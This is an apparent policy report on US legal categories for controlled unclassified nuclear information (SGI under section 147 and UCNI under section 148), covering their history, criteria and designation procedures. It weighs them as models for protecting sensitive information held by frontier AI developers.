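# Nuclear Safeguards Information and Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information as precedents for AI

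## Why Congress controlled nuclear information without classifying it

Safeguards Information (SGI) and Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI) are legally controlled in the United States but not classified. SGI covers security details of nuclear facilities and shipments regulated by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear power. UCNI covers government information on the design or security of defence nuclear facilities, materials and weapons. It is controlled by the Department of Energy (DOE), which runs the nuclear weapons complex. Congress created SGI in 1980 and UCNI in 1981 by adding sections 147 and 148 to the Atomic Energy Act, the 1954 law that governs nuclear materials, facilities and information.

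People who leak SGI or UCNI face penalties, but nobody needs a security clearance to receive either. A security clearance is a government finding, after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information. The two categories are therefore a possible model for sensitive information about frontier AI, most of which is at private companies whose staff hold no clearances.

### Two kinds of classified information

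Before 1980 the government had two ways to keep nuclear information secret, and both required clearances. Congress created one, Restricted Data, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it with small changes in 1954. Restricted Data means all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. No official has to decide first that a document is sensitive. Because the definition covers "all data", lawyers often call such information "born classified", even when a private person works it out without government help. The government has tested that reading in court only once, inconclusively, in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). Officials may remove subjects from the category but not add new ones.

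The other kind of classified information, national security information, rests on an executive order, which a president issues without Congress. Officials use the order to classify information when they judge that its disclosure would damage national security. The order in force in 1980 was Executive Order 12065, which President Carter had signed in 1978. Both kinds of classified document carry a level of Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Security*, a reader needs a clearance at least as high as the document's level and a need to know, meaning a finding that the person requires that particular information to do an authorised job.

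A power plant's security plan fits badly into this scheme. It covers guards, alarms and locks, not weapon design. Such details would count as national security information rather than Restricted Data, according to the National Research Council committee report *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long classified them for the fuel plants that hold weapon-usable quantities of nuclear material. But an ordinary power station is run by a private utility, and its guards and the local police have to work from the plan. Classifying it would have meant giving all of them security clearances.

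### What the Freedom of Information Act exposed

Leaving the plans unclassified also made them harder to withhold from the public. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966, anyone may ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Cyr and Reyes (2005) told the NRC's commissioners in *Task Force Report on Public Disclosure of Security-Related Information* that staff must review a requested record line by line and may withhold only the parts an exemption covers.

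Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was asked for five viewgraphs (projector slides) prepared for a briefing, it released one and withheld the other four as classified under Executive Order 12065. Three of the four were titled "Sabotage Rationale". The exemption could also hold up on appeal. In *Abbotts v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1985), Judge Tamm reversed an order that would have made the NRC disclose information about protecting nuclear facilities from terrorists, because the lower court had applied Exemption 1 wrongly.

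None of this helped with an unclassified document. The natural route for withholding one was Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute protects, but Congress had just tightened it. The 1966 wording covered anything "specifically exempted from disclosure by statute", and in *Administrator, Federal Aviation Administration v. Robertson* (1975) the Supreme Court accepted an aviation statute that left the agency broad discretion over what to withhold. *The Freedom of Information Act and Nondisclosure Provisions in Other Federal Laws* (Congressional Research Service, 2010) recounts how Congress amended the exemption in 1976 to overturn that decision. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the Act, a statute now qualifies only if it leaves the agency no discretion, or if it sets particular criteria for withholding or refers to particular types of matter. The Congressional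 Research Service adds that in statutes passed since 2009, Congress must also state clearly that it intends to create an exemption.

After 1976, a general duty to keep nuclear plants safe would hardly have justified refusing a FOIA request, so the NRC needed a statute specifically about safeguards information. It also needed a statute to control information held by others, because FOIA exemptions only allow an agency to withhold its own records. They give it no power to stop a utility or contractor from sharing a security plan. Under section 146 of the Atomic Energy Act, as codified, the agency "shall have no power to control or restrict the dissemination of information" except as a law grants it.

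There is little direct evidence of the NRC's concerns, but the available sources agree. The National Academies committee wrote in a footnote that a major motivation for section 147 was the NRC's concern that it could not otherwise restrict the release of licensees' security arrangements. The NRC's chairman, John Ahearne, gave a similar explanation while the bill was still before Congress. In a letter of 12 June 1980 to the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association that had asked for such a law, he wrote that the NRC had requested section 147 to exempt certain safeguards information from FOIA (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1980). The NRC could already use FOIA's Exemption 4, which protects confidential commercial information and can cover security details that a licensee supplies, as Cyr and Reyes pointed out. But that exemption concerns business confidentiality, while a request for a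 plant's guard schedule raises a security concern.

### Section 147

The NRC made its proposal before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, after which Congress rewrote much of the agency's law. In *Public Law 96-295, the NRC's FY 1980 Authorization Act*, the agency's legal director, Shapar (1980), dated the proposal to "several years" before enactment. By the summer of 1979, the argument had narrowed to how much the section should cover and how likely the harm had to be.

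Representative Preyer (1979), who chaired a House subcommittee on government information, thought the NRC was asking for too much. The draft would have protected general studies of security as well as the plans of particular plants, and one paragraph did not specify which aspects of programmes, procedures or structures the NRC could withhold. He wrote that the agency's discretion would be "essentially unqualified". He also wanted to change the condition that disclosure "could have" a significant adverse effect to "is likely to have", so that the NRC would need more than a theoretical possibility of harm to withhold information.

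Joseph Hendrie, then the NRC's chairman, accepted most of the narrower wording on general studies but rejected the change to the harm test. His reply for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) reported his lawyers' view that "is likely to" might require the agency to prove a better than even chance that disclosure would endanger the public by making theft or sabotage easier. "I doubt that is provable," he wrote. He reasoned that plants have guards because an attack is possible and its consequences would be grave, although nobody can show that one is probable. A secrecy rule that required proof of probability would therefore fail to cover the security measures it was meant to protect.

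Congress chose wording between the two. Under section 147, the NRC may withhold information only if disclosure "could reasonably be expected to have a significant adverse effect" on public health and safety or the common defence, by significantly increasing the likelihood of theft, diversion or sabotage. In their report on the bill, the House and Senate negotiators took this to require "some probability" of such an effect, which is nearer to Hendrie's position than to Preyer's. The sceptics got more of what they wanted on scope. The enacted text, now the U.S. Code's *Safeguards information* section, applies to information that "specifically identifies a licensee's or applicant's detailed" measures, and it omits the clause on general studies. The NRC's draft would have operated "notwithstanding" FOIA, whereas the enacted section is "subject to" Exemption 3. The NRC must also seek public comment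 on its regulations under the section. Shapar told colleagues that most of Congress's changes were meant to hold the agency to the minimum restrictions necessary.

Congress attached section 147 to the NRC's annual budget authorisation, *Public Law 96-295*, which the president signed on 30 June 1980. Section 147 filled both gaps by letting the NRC refuse FOIA requests for SGI and make rules binding other people who held the information, backed by civil and criminal penalties.

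A court applied section 147 within eight months. An activist group had asked the NRC for records on shipments of spent reactor fuel, which numbered about 170 in the United States in 1980. The dispute narrowed to summaries of how well local police could respond to an emergency call, and a list of the stretches of road where the escorts' mobile telephones worked badly or not at all. Although the group had filed its requests before section 147 existed, Judge Green (1981), in *Virginia Sunshine Alliance v. NRC*, applied the law as it stood on the day of her decision and let the NRC withhold everything under Exemption 3. The NRC had also claimed Exemption 4, but she did not rule on it, so the case leaves open whether the agency would have won without the new statute. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit affirmed the judgment for her reasons in *Virginia Sunshine Alliance v. Nuclear Regulatory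 Commission* (1981).

### Section 148

Section 147 protects the plans of companies that hold or seek NRC licences. It did not cover the government's own weapons plants and laboratories, and by 1981 Congress and DOE were worried about terrorist attacks on them. DOE gave this account of UCNI's origin in the Federal Register's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2008), and named section 147 as the precedent for section 148.

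Section 148 became law on 4 December 1981 as part of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 97-90* (1981). Other sources also date the amendment to 1981, but DOE's account dates it to 1982, probably because the act's short title ends in "Act of 1982". That year refers to the 1982 fiscal year, for which the act authorised spending.

DOE had been classifying information since its beginnings, but it explained in the Federal Register that it needed an unclassified category because some sensitive information could not be classified "for operational or legal reasons". The operational reason was that police officers and firefighters who may have to enter a DOE site need its emergency plans and its building layouts, which show where radioactive material is and where critical work goes on. DOE considered it infeasible to classify so many documents and then clear everyone whose job required them. UCNI allowed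 DOE to give a building's layout to a fire brigade and still refuse it to a member of the public who filed a FOIA request.

This rationale is sensible but thinly documented. The National Academies committee had seen only one document that gave it, an unsigned two-page DOE paper dated February 1994, more than twelve years after enactment. None of the studies the committee received contained figures showing that classification was impractical. The 2008 account supports the rationale only in general terms, because DOE did not specify the operational reasons in it.

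The legal reason was that DOE's lawyers had traditionally read the Atomic Energy Act as barring the department from classifying even new information in an area of Restricted Data it had declassified, unless it had reserved the right to do so at the time. UCNI gave the department a way to recover some control. Section 148 covers, among other subjects, information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons that the government has removed from the Restricted Data category.

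| | Safeguards Information | Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 147, 30 June 1980 | Section 148, 4 December 1981 |
| Agency | NRC | DOE |
| Whose information | Companies and others that hold or seek an NRC licence | The government, on atomic energy defence programmes |
| Subjects | Accounting and security measures for nuclear material; security and location of plant equipment vital to safety | Design of production and utilisation facilities (broadly, plants that make nuclear material and reactors that use it); security of those facilities and of nuclear material; weapon design information that was once Restricted Data |
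| Named harms | Theft, diversion or sabotage of the material or facility | Illegal production of nuclear weapons; theft, diversion or sabotage of nuclear materials, equipment or facilities |

### The same question for AI

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, also hold information that could do harm in the wrong hands. A developer's security plan describes how it protects its model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, and closely resembles a power plant's security plan. Unpublished training methods are more like the design information in section 148, since a rival company or a foreign state could build from them. Acceleration metrics, which measure how much AI speeds up or carries out a developer's own AI research, have no close nuclear counterpart. Examples include the share of the company's research code that its models write and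 the time a project takes with and without AI help. These figures would not help a burglar, but they may show a rival how far behind it is and where to spend its money. The nearest comparison may be the size of the nuclear stockpile. The National Academies committee wanted the government to reconsider keeping that number secret because it would make no difference to a country seeking its first weapons.

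The public and its officials, though, have good reason to want acceleration metrics, because without them they can hardly judge how fast the technology is moving. Companies can already keep these figures secret as trade secrets. A legal category for such information would matter most when a company has to share it with outsiders, such as a regulator whose files are open to FOIA requests or an evaluator without a clearance. A category written for such sharing could let more people see the figures than see them now, but it could also give a company and its regulator a legal reason to withhold them from everyone else.

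## Deciding what is Safeguards Information at a licensed facility

Most documents at a nuclear power plant are not SGI, including many that the utility would rather not publish. To qualify, information must be unclassified, concern a company in the NRC's licensing system, describe one of a few subjects in detail, and be useful enough to a thief or saboteur. These tests come from section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act (U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*). The NRC's rules for applying them are in *Protection of Safeguards Information* (10 CFR 73.21 to 73.23).

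### Licensees and applicants

Section 147 covers only "a licensee's or applicant's" arrangements, so DOE's weapons plants fall under section 148 instead. The same wording excludes a chemical plant next to a reactor, no matter how dangerous the plant's tanks are or how detailed its guards' instructions are.

Section 73.21 requires every licensee, applicant "or other person who produces, receives, or acquires" SGI to protect it. A security contractor with a copy of a plant's plan therefore has the same duty as the plant's owner. So does the local police force, although the NRC presumes that police procedures for protecting information are good enough.

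### Detailed measures and vital equipment

For special nuclear material, section 147 covers security measures and "control and accounting procedures", the records and checks a plant uses to track its material. For source material (broadly, natural uranium and thorium) and byproduct material (mostly radioactive substances that reactors produce, such as the isotopes in industrial equipment), it covers only security measures. In both cases the NRC must first determine what quantities are significant, which excludes very small holdings. The section also covers the location of "certain plant equipment vital to the safety" of a reactor or similar plant, and the measures that protect that equipment.

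The information must also "specifically identif[y]" the company's "detailed" measures. Even a very detailed engineering study of how alarms fail across the whole industry is not SGI, because it doesn't identify any particular licensee's measures. A sentence in a utility's annual report about the armed guards at a named plant is not SGI either, because it gives no detail.

### Help to a thief or saboteur

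Information that passes those tests must also meet section 147's adverse effect test, which requires that disclosure could reasonably be expected to do significant harm by significantly increasing the likelihood of theft, diversion or sabotage. The harm must come through one of those acts, so a report that only embarrasses the owner, frightens the neighbours or helps a competitor fails the test, even if the damage is large. The word "significantly" excludes details that would tell an attacker little more than he could learn by looking through the fence.

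In practice a licensee seldom has to estimate any likelihoods, because the NRC has done so in advance for the classes of document listed in Section 73.22. These include a site's physical security plan, alarm layouts, patrol schedules, lock combinations, and the size, weapons and arrival times of the forces that would respond to an attack. When the NRC issued the current version of the list in *Protection of Safeguards Information* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2008), it made a single finding that disclosure of SGI met the statutory test. A security manager deciding whether a patrol schedule is SGI only has to check the list.

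Engineering and safety analyses, however, are SGI only if they reveal site-specific details whose disclosure would meet the statutory standard, so someone has to judge each one.

One entry on the list, the "adversary characteristics document", is hard to reconcile with the statute. It accompanies the NRC's description of the attackers that plants must be able to repel. An attacker would certainly want it, but on its face it describes the threat, not any particular licensee's security measures. The NRC could reply that knowing the threat a plant must meet reveals roughly how strong its defences are. Even so, an agency that both writes the list and decides what fits can stretch a narrow statute through regulation.

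### Limits on the NRC's power

Congress gave the NRC no authority under the Atomic Energy Act to prohibit public disclosure of the routes and quantities of shipments of source material, byproduct material, high-level waste or used reactor fuel. People who live along a road can therefore learn whether used fuel travels on it, and how much. The list does not include special nuclear material, so this limit does not cover shipments of plutonium.

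The NRC treats schedules and itineraries for specific shipments as SGI until ten days after the last shipment in a series. An itinerary is similar to a route, and the distinction depends on whether an attacker could use the information to work out where a particular lorry will be and when.

Section 147 also gives no authority to withhold information from "duly authorized committees of the Congress". Courts may review the NRC's decisions under the Freedom of Information Act's procedures. Whenever the NRC issues a regulation or order under the section, it must report to Congress, identifying the type of information, justifying the finding of harm and explaining why a lighter restriction would not be enough. It also had to report every quarter on how it was applying its rules until May 2000, when a general law ended this and many similar reports.

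The broadest limit requires the NRC to apply "the minimum restrictions needed" to protect the public and the common defence. In its notices of 2005, 2006 and 2008, the NRC stated briefly that its requirements met this standard, but also acknowledged that it protects SGI more like classified information than like other sensitive unclassified information. Such strict protection could still be the minimum needed if the danger were great enough. But the duty does not seem to have led the NRC to write light rules, and in 2026 the agency itself described some of its rules as too strict.

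### Who makes the designation

The company that writes a document decides whether it is Safeguards Information (SGI). Sections 73.21 to 73.23 do not require the NRC to approve the decision first. The document must carry the words "Safeguards Information" and a conspicuous marking at the top and bottom of every page. The first page must also give the name, title and organisation of the individual who made the decision, the date, and a warning of civil and criminal sanctions. Section 73.22 calls this individual "authorized" but does not require any training or examination for the role.

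Authors don't have to mark which passages are sensitive, except in correspondence with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), such as cover letters. In other documents, a single paragraph of Safeguards Information (SGI) can make an entire long report subject to SGI controls. The NRC confirmed this in 2008, when it declined to decontrol parts of documents on request because a partly decontrolled document would still need SGI handling.

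The duty to designate also falls on outsiders who take part in NRC licensing hearings, such as states and citizens' groups. A state official told the NRC that these parties would struggle to judge whether their own safety analyses were SGI, and that fear of penalties would make them mark too much. The official proposed a provisional label, "may contain safeguards information", which would stand until NRC staff decided. The NRC refused because it expected parties to use the label without careful analysis, which would put more documents under control in the meantime. It offered advice from its staff instead. A group that works out a plant's weaknesses for itself may therefore find that it has written SGI and cannot publish it.

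A document must be removed from the Safeguards Information category when its contents no longer meet the criteria. The NRC can remove it, as can others who have NRC approval or consult whoever made the original designation. Except for shipment schedules, the regulations set no expiry date or review timetable, so a document can stay marked indefinitely if nobody asks whether it still meets the criteria.

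### The widening after September 2001

Section 147 lets the NRC act by regulation or by order, and requires prior public comment only for regulations. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the agency issued orders to power reactors, fuel plants and some holders of source and byproduct material. Some orders added new types of information to plants' existing SGI programmes. Others went to companies new to SGI, including firms that make or first distribute items containing radioactive material, which received theirs in November 2003.

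The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2005) proposed replacing the orders with a regulation. An order applies only to the licensees it names, so a company that applied for a licence later might not be covered. The agency also had a policy against relying indefinitely on orders for requirements that should apply generally.

The proposal drew 25 comment letters, plus 622 substantially identical letters from members of the public. Congress then passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which widened the NRC's power to require fingerprints from people who see SGI, so the agency had to revise its proposal. It published the new version, *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2006), in October 2006 and received ten letters. The final rule followed in October 2008 and took effect on 23 February 2009. The NRC had therefore regulated much of the wider category through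 orders for more than seven years after the attacks.

The final rule extended the SGI regulations to more research reactors and fuel plants, to holders of source and byproduct material, and to vendors, which may design reactors without operating them. It also added guard training and weaknesses in security systems to the information covered. The 2005 proposal had listed "corrected" weaknesses, while the later versions listed "uncorrected" ones. Under the present text, an uncorrected defect is SGI. Before disclosing a corrected defect, a person must consider whether other licensees have similar systems, since the same defect may remain uncorrected at another plant.

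The NRC declined one commenter's request to widen the category to include, in some cases, the types and quantities of radioactive material listed on a licence. It said that limits on what a company may possess are generally not SGI, although it might withhold figures on other grounds, for example if they showed how much a site actually held compared with its limit. That answer follows from the statute, because a quantity of material is not a security measure.

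### Modified Handling

Some of the orders had introduced lighter rules, called Safeguards Information–Modified Handling, for cases where disclosure would do less harm. The 2006 notice stressed that this was not a new type of information. The legal test and penalties are the same, and a reader must still have a need to know, undergo a criminal history check and be found trustworthy. Only the rules for storing and sending the documents differ.

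| | Standard handling (73.22) | Modified Handling (73.23) |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | Power reactors; plants with a "formula quantity" (the NRC's top class of weapon-usable material); uranium conversion, enrichment and fuel fabrication plants; independent stores for used fuel; geological repositories | Non-power reactors, such as research reactors, with special nuclear material of moderate or low strategic significance |
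| Shipments | Formula quantities; more than 100 grams of irradiated fuel | Smaller quantities of special nuclear material |
| Unattended papers | Locked security storage container | Locked file drawer or cabinet |
| Computers | Stand-alone machines with no link to a network that unauthorised people use | Computers assigned to the facility, with a password or encryption; encrypted files may cross a network |

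The lighter tier used to be wider. In 2008 the NRC described it as covering certain quantities of source, byproduct and special nuclear material, but the only facilities section 73.21 now assigns to it are non-power reactors. If neither tier's description fits a piece of SGI, the heavier standard rules apply unless the NRC sets different requirements by order or regulation.

### The regulation in 2025 and 2026

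The text of sections 73.21 to 73.23 in force in February 2026 had not changed since December 2024 at the latest. On 26 June 2026, the NRC proposed to loosen the handling rules as part of a larger revision of its security requirements, which President Trump had ordered in May 2025. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) described the current limits on computers and telephones as "very restrictive" and inconsistent with SGI's unclassified status. It also noted that plants defend against terrorists and other non-state attackers, not foreign governments.

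Under the proposal, licensees could discuss SGI over commercial systems that meet a federal encryption standard, without asking the NRC to approve each one. They could also view it from networked computers if the files stayed on a protected central system. The security controls would be those the government already recommends for its Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) programme, which protects sensitive unclassified information across the government.

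One reason is that cybersecurity has improved since 2008. The other is that the NRC found stand-alone computers were a particular burden for companies designing new reactors, which want to work on security and engineering together. An AI developer would have even more difficulty, since nearly all of its work happens on networked machines.

These changes concern handling and do not change the statutory test. Comments were due by 27 July, and the NRC then issued an *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026). The proposal was probably still pending in October, because FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reported that the agency was calling that rule, which covers a different subject, the first major change to its reactor regulations since the president's order.

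### Three documents from one reactor

Suppose a utility with a licensed power reactor has three documents to sort. The first is its guard-response plan, which gives the number of armed responders on each shift, their weapons, their positions and the time the local police need to arrive. The plan is SGI under the standard rules because it details a licensee's own security measures and the regulation specifically lists the size, weapons and arrival times of response forces. The NRC has already decided that disclosing these details could cause harm.

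Details of a plant's security can be SGI even when part of the subject is public. The NRC's public regulations require at least ten armed responders at a power reactor (the 2026 proposal would drop the number). But the number of responders at a particular plant, and how fast they can reach a given door, are SGI.

The second document is a page for visitors explaining that two fences surround the plant, with cameras and patrols between them. It concerns a licensee's security but is not detailed enough to be SGI. The regulation supports this conclusion, since it protects drawings and alarm layouts only where they show features "not easily discernible by members of the public". If the utility added a map of the sensors and their wiring, that map would be SGI, but the utility could still give visitors the rest of the page.

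The third document, a safety report, is harder to classify. It analyses what would happen if pumps, valves or power supplies failed, and its floor plans show where they are. The statute's phrase about the location of vital equipment might cover much of the report if read broadly, but the regulation is narrower. It protects lists and locations of equipment that a document explicitly identifies as vital for physical protection, as security plans and similar analyses do. An ordinary floor plan that shows a pump does not meet that description.

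The author must then apply the adverse effect test to the analysis. A chapter on how the reactor responds to a burst pipe would normally go in the public file, because it explains an accident but gives an attacker little help in causing one. A chapter that identified the few components a saboteur would have to destroy together, and the rooms they are in, would probably be SGI. One such chapter would make the whole report subject to SGI controls, so it is sensible to put it in a separate enclosure. The marking rules provide for this by allowing a cover letter to state that it needs no protection once the attached SGI is removed.

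### Why private companies are within reach

The utility wrote all three documents with its own staff and at its own expense. The NRC could control the guard plan without owning or classifying it. For anyone drafting an AI category, the most important feature of SGI is that it applies to information that private companies create and own. It can do so because the NRC licenses those companies and therefore knows who they are. The 2005 proposal wrote the duty to protect SGI into the rules on licence applications and the conditions of licences, so a company accepts the duty along with the permission to operate.

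Frontier developers need no comparable federal licence to train or sell a model. If Congress copied section 147 and changed only the subject from nuclear security to AI security, the words "a licensee's or applicant's" would cover nobody. Congress would also have to create a licensing system or find another legal way to identify and bind the companies.

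## Deciding what is Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information

At a licensed nuclear plant, the author of a document decides whether it is SGI. For UCNI, a senior DOE official decides which kinds of information qualify and approves written guidance that lists them. A trained employee, called a Reviewing Official, then checks individual documents against the guidance.

The criteria come from section 148 of the Atomic Energy Act, now the U.S. Code's *Dissemination of unclassified information* section, and from DOE's regulation, 10 CFR Part 1017. DOE issued the regulation in 1985 and rewrote it in 2008. Under section 1017.7 of the 2008 version, printed in the Federal Register, information is UCNI only if it meets all five of these criteria:

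1. It is government information.
2. It concerns atomic energy defence programmes.
3. It falls within at least one of three subject areas: the design of production or utilisation facilities; security measures for those facilities, or for nuclear material inside them or in transit; and the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons or components that were once Restricted Data.
4. It meets the adverse effect test.
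5. No exemption covers it.

The current regulation has the same five requirements. The original version, which DOE published in the Federal Register in April 1985, had two more. Officials had to control only as much information as necessary, and they could not control information as UCNI for a forbidden purpose, such as hiding a mistake. DOE kept both requirements in 2008 but moved them out of the list.

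The second criterion excludes information about civilian nuclear power from UCNI. Congress added this limit to Section 148 in January 1983, thirteen months after it created the category, by inserting the words "with respect to atomic energy defense programs."

DOE's definition of these programmes covers government activities, equipment and facilities that are "capable of" making, testing, moving or retiring nuclear weapons, or of producing, using or transporting material for weapons or military reactors. The 1985 wording covered only those "utilized or engaged in" such work. DOE explained the change in its 2007 Federal Register proposal, using the example of gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium. The government no longer enriched uranium for weapons that way, but a terrorist or a country seeking weapons could still misuse the technology. DOE presented the whole revision as a way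 to prevent over-broad controls, but this change widened the category.

### Facilities on a closed list

Two of the three subject areas depend on the terms "production facility" and "utilisation facility". The Atomic Energy Act defines both broadly, as equipment that can make or use special nuclear material in significant quantities. The 1985 regulation used the terms without defining them. The 2008 regulation added definitions that "include only" the equipment on these lists:

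| Production facilities | Utilisation facilities |
|---|---|
| Government uranium enrichment equipment | Government equipment that uses special nuclear material to research, develop, produce or test nuclear weapons, their components or weapon-usable material |
| Government plutonium production reactors, and equipment that enriches, separates or purifies plutonium | Naval propulsion reactors, and military reactors and power sources that use special nuclear material |
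| Other equipment of these kinds that uses related technology the government provided | Reactors that produce tritium (a form of hydrogen used in weapons), and government research reactors |

DOE can add to these lists only by amending the regulation, so an official who thinks a building is sensitive cannot declare it a utilisation facility.

One commenter objected that the definitions described "any equipment or device" and not a facility. DOE replied that the wording came from the Act and should not be confused with the everyday meaning of "facility". A single site can therefore contain both listed equipment and buildings that these parts of the category do not cover.

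DOE's examples show how the lists work. Suppose three DOE sites each have a guard schedule. DOE or its contractors wrote all three schedules, so they are all government information.

The first schedule is from the Pantex Plant in Texas, which uses special nuclear material to produce nuclear weapons. Pantex is a utilisation facility and clearly belongs to a defence programme. The schedule describes the plant's physical protection, one of the three subject areas. An attacker could use it to learn when few guards are on duty, so it would probably meet the adverse effect test. No exemption applies, so the schedule is UCNI. Information about a listed facility must meet all the criteria, so the Pantex canteen menu, for example, is not UCNI.

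The Kansas City Plant makes electronic and mechanical parts for nuclear weapons but uses no special nuclear material. Its guard schedule concerns a defence programme but fails the third criterion, because DOE does not count the plant as a utilisation facility. According to DOE's *Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI) Reviewing Official Training* (2015), security details that are UCNI at Pantex are only "Official Use Only" at Kansas City. That was DOE's weaker label for unclassified information that a FOIA exemption might cover, and DOE has been replacing it with the government-wide CUI label. Some other documents at Kansas City could still be UCNI. For example, a drawing of a weapon component that was once Restricted Data falls under the third subject area, which applies wherever the drawing is kept.

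The last schedule is for Yucca Mountain, the planned nuclear waste repository in Nevada. DOE reasoned in 2007 that storing special nuclear material is not using it, so Yucca Mountain is not a utilisation facility and UCNI controls cannot apply to it. DOE reached the same conclusion about the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a waste repository in New Mexico. This was a change for that site, because the 1985 regulation had exempted most information about it but not its security arrangements.

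A closed list makes these answers predictable, but it also leaves gaps. A thief could benefit from a repository's guard schedule, but DOE would have to protect it under some other authority. DOE could also have made the storage rule firmer by stating it in the regulation. When a commenter asked why it had not, DOE replied that it saw no need to list what the definitions left out. DOE's 2015 training slides gave the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility, which stores enriched uranium, as an example of activities within a site that can qualify. That example is hard to reconcile with what DOE wrote in 2007.

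### The adverse effect test

Section 1017.10 repeats the test in section 148 almost word for word. Unauthorised disclosure must be reasonably likely to have a "significant adverse effect" on public health and safety or on the common defence and security, and it must do so by significantly increasing the likelihood of one of two harms:

- illegal production of a nuclear weapon
- theft, diversion or sabotage of nuclear material, equipment or facilities.

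Unlike the test for SGI, the test for UCNI covers the illegal production of nuclear weapons. DOE defines production as illegal if it violates domestic law, such as the Atomic Energy Act, or international law, such as the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The UCNI designation can therefore protect information that would help a foreign government build a bomb, as well as information that would help someone break into a plant.

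An official has to find both a significant harm and a significant increase in its likelihood. One commenter asked DOE to delete "significant" before "adverse effect", because with that word the sentence described information that DOE's guidance would already classify. DOE refused because the statute sets the standard. But the test's wording does not clearly separate UCNI from classified information. DOE may be able to classify a document if its disclosure would seriously harm national security, and most UCNI subject areas overlap with classified ones.

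Section 148 also lets the Secretary, when judging how much disclosure would raise the likelihood of harm, consider what that likelihood would be if the information had never been available. Section 147 does not mention this baseline. Suppose an old report on plutonium processing is already in several foreign libraries. Releasing DOE's copy might add almost nothing to the existing danger, but it might add a great deal compared with a world in which nobody had ever seen the report. Section 148 seems to allow the second comparison, which makes it easier for partly public information to meet the test.

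The 1985 regulation allowed officials making these judgements to consider how the information might help a criminal to choose a target, to plan and carry out an attack, to measure its success, to make or acquire a nuclear explosive, or to spread hazardous nuclear material. It gave examples of relevant information for each. Building plans, for instance, could help a criminal plan an attack, and information about the consequences of sabotaging particular equipment could help measure the attack's success.

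The 2008 regulation omits this list and instead defines two new terms. "Essential technology-related information" is information that could significantly increase the likelihood of illegal weapon production, and "exploitable security-related information" is information that could do the same for theft, diversion or sabotage. DOE expected these definitions to eliminate ambiguity, but they mostly restate the test. Sections 1017.7 to 1017.17, which govern how officials identify and mark UCNI, use neither term. An official with a borderline document would probably have learned more from the old list.

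### Exemptions

Section 1017.11 exempts four kinds of information, even if they meet every other criterion:

- SGI, which the NRC controls
- basic scientific information, meaning the results of research directed at "increasing fundamental scientific knowledge or understanding rather than any practical application"
- radiation exposure data and all other personal health information
- information about the transport of low-level radioactive waste.

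The exemption for basic science depends on the purpose of the research, not on how dangerous the results are. A study of how plutonium atoms bond is exempt if it was done to understand plutonium. If engineers made the same measurements to improve a separation plant, the exemption would not apply, although DOE would still have to show that the results met the other criteria for UCNI. Under the health exemption, DOE cannot withhold a worker's own radiation records as UCNI, even if someone could infer from them what the worker's building is used for.

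The 1985 list also exempted applied science outside the three subject areas, safety information that protected employees, and information on public health and the environment. DOE removed these exemptions in 2008 because it thought the new facility definitions had made them unnecessary. The change probably made little legal difference, because the old safety and environmental exemptions did not cover any detail that revealed "an exploitable vulnerability or design element that is UCNI". But officials lost a reminder that a report on contaminated groundwater should normally be public, because the facility definitions do not include one.

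### Guidance and Reviewing Officials

Under the 1985 regulation, Controlling Officials applied the adverse effect test. The Secretary could give this role to the Deputy Secretary, the Under Secretary, the heads of major DOE offices and the managers of its regional operations offices, and they could sometimes pass it on. In 2008 DOE abolished the position and reserved the test for the Secretary or a designee. DOE Order 471.1B, issued in March 2010, gave the job to the director of DOE's Office of Classification. The director had to coordinate with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, on information in its area.

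The director's decisions go into guidance. Some guides cover a subject, such as plutonium processing or high explosives in nuclear weapons, and apply throughout DOE, while others apply to one site. Under the 2010 order, someone must review each guide at least every five years and, if it is out of date, submit a revision within 180 days.

DOE's training illustrates a guide with an invented "Pear Program", in which officials inspect pears at DOE facilities:

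| Information | Status |
|---|---|
| Pears will be inspected | Unclassified, with no UCNI control |
| A particular type of pear will be inspected at a named facility, with no date or time | UCNI at a listed facility; Official Use Only elsewhere |
| The date and time of a planned inspection, but not the type of pear | UCNI |
| The date, the time and the type of pear | Classified until the inspection is over |

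The director has already judged what a thief might do with an inspection date, so a Reviewing Official using this guide only has to find the right line. The example also shows how close UCNI can be to classified information, because adding the type of pear to a controlled date makes the combination classified.

Anyone at DOE who writes or holds a document and thinks it may contain UCNI must send it to a Reviewing Official before finalising it, filing it or sending it outside the organisation. DOE's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2024) repeats this requirement almost word for word. If the official finds UCNI, the front of the document must carry the official's name and organisation, the date and the guidance used. An SGI marking also identifies the person who made the decision, but does not have to cite guidance. Citing the guidance makes a UCNI decision easier to check, because another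 official can look up the same guidance.

DOE employees, contractors, staff of other agencies and some other people with access to UCNI can become Reviewing Officials. Each must complete DOE-approved training and pass a test on using the guidance. The appointment lasts at most three years, applies only to the person's current job and does not pass to a colleague who fills in. Anyone who needs the authority for longer must take another test.

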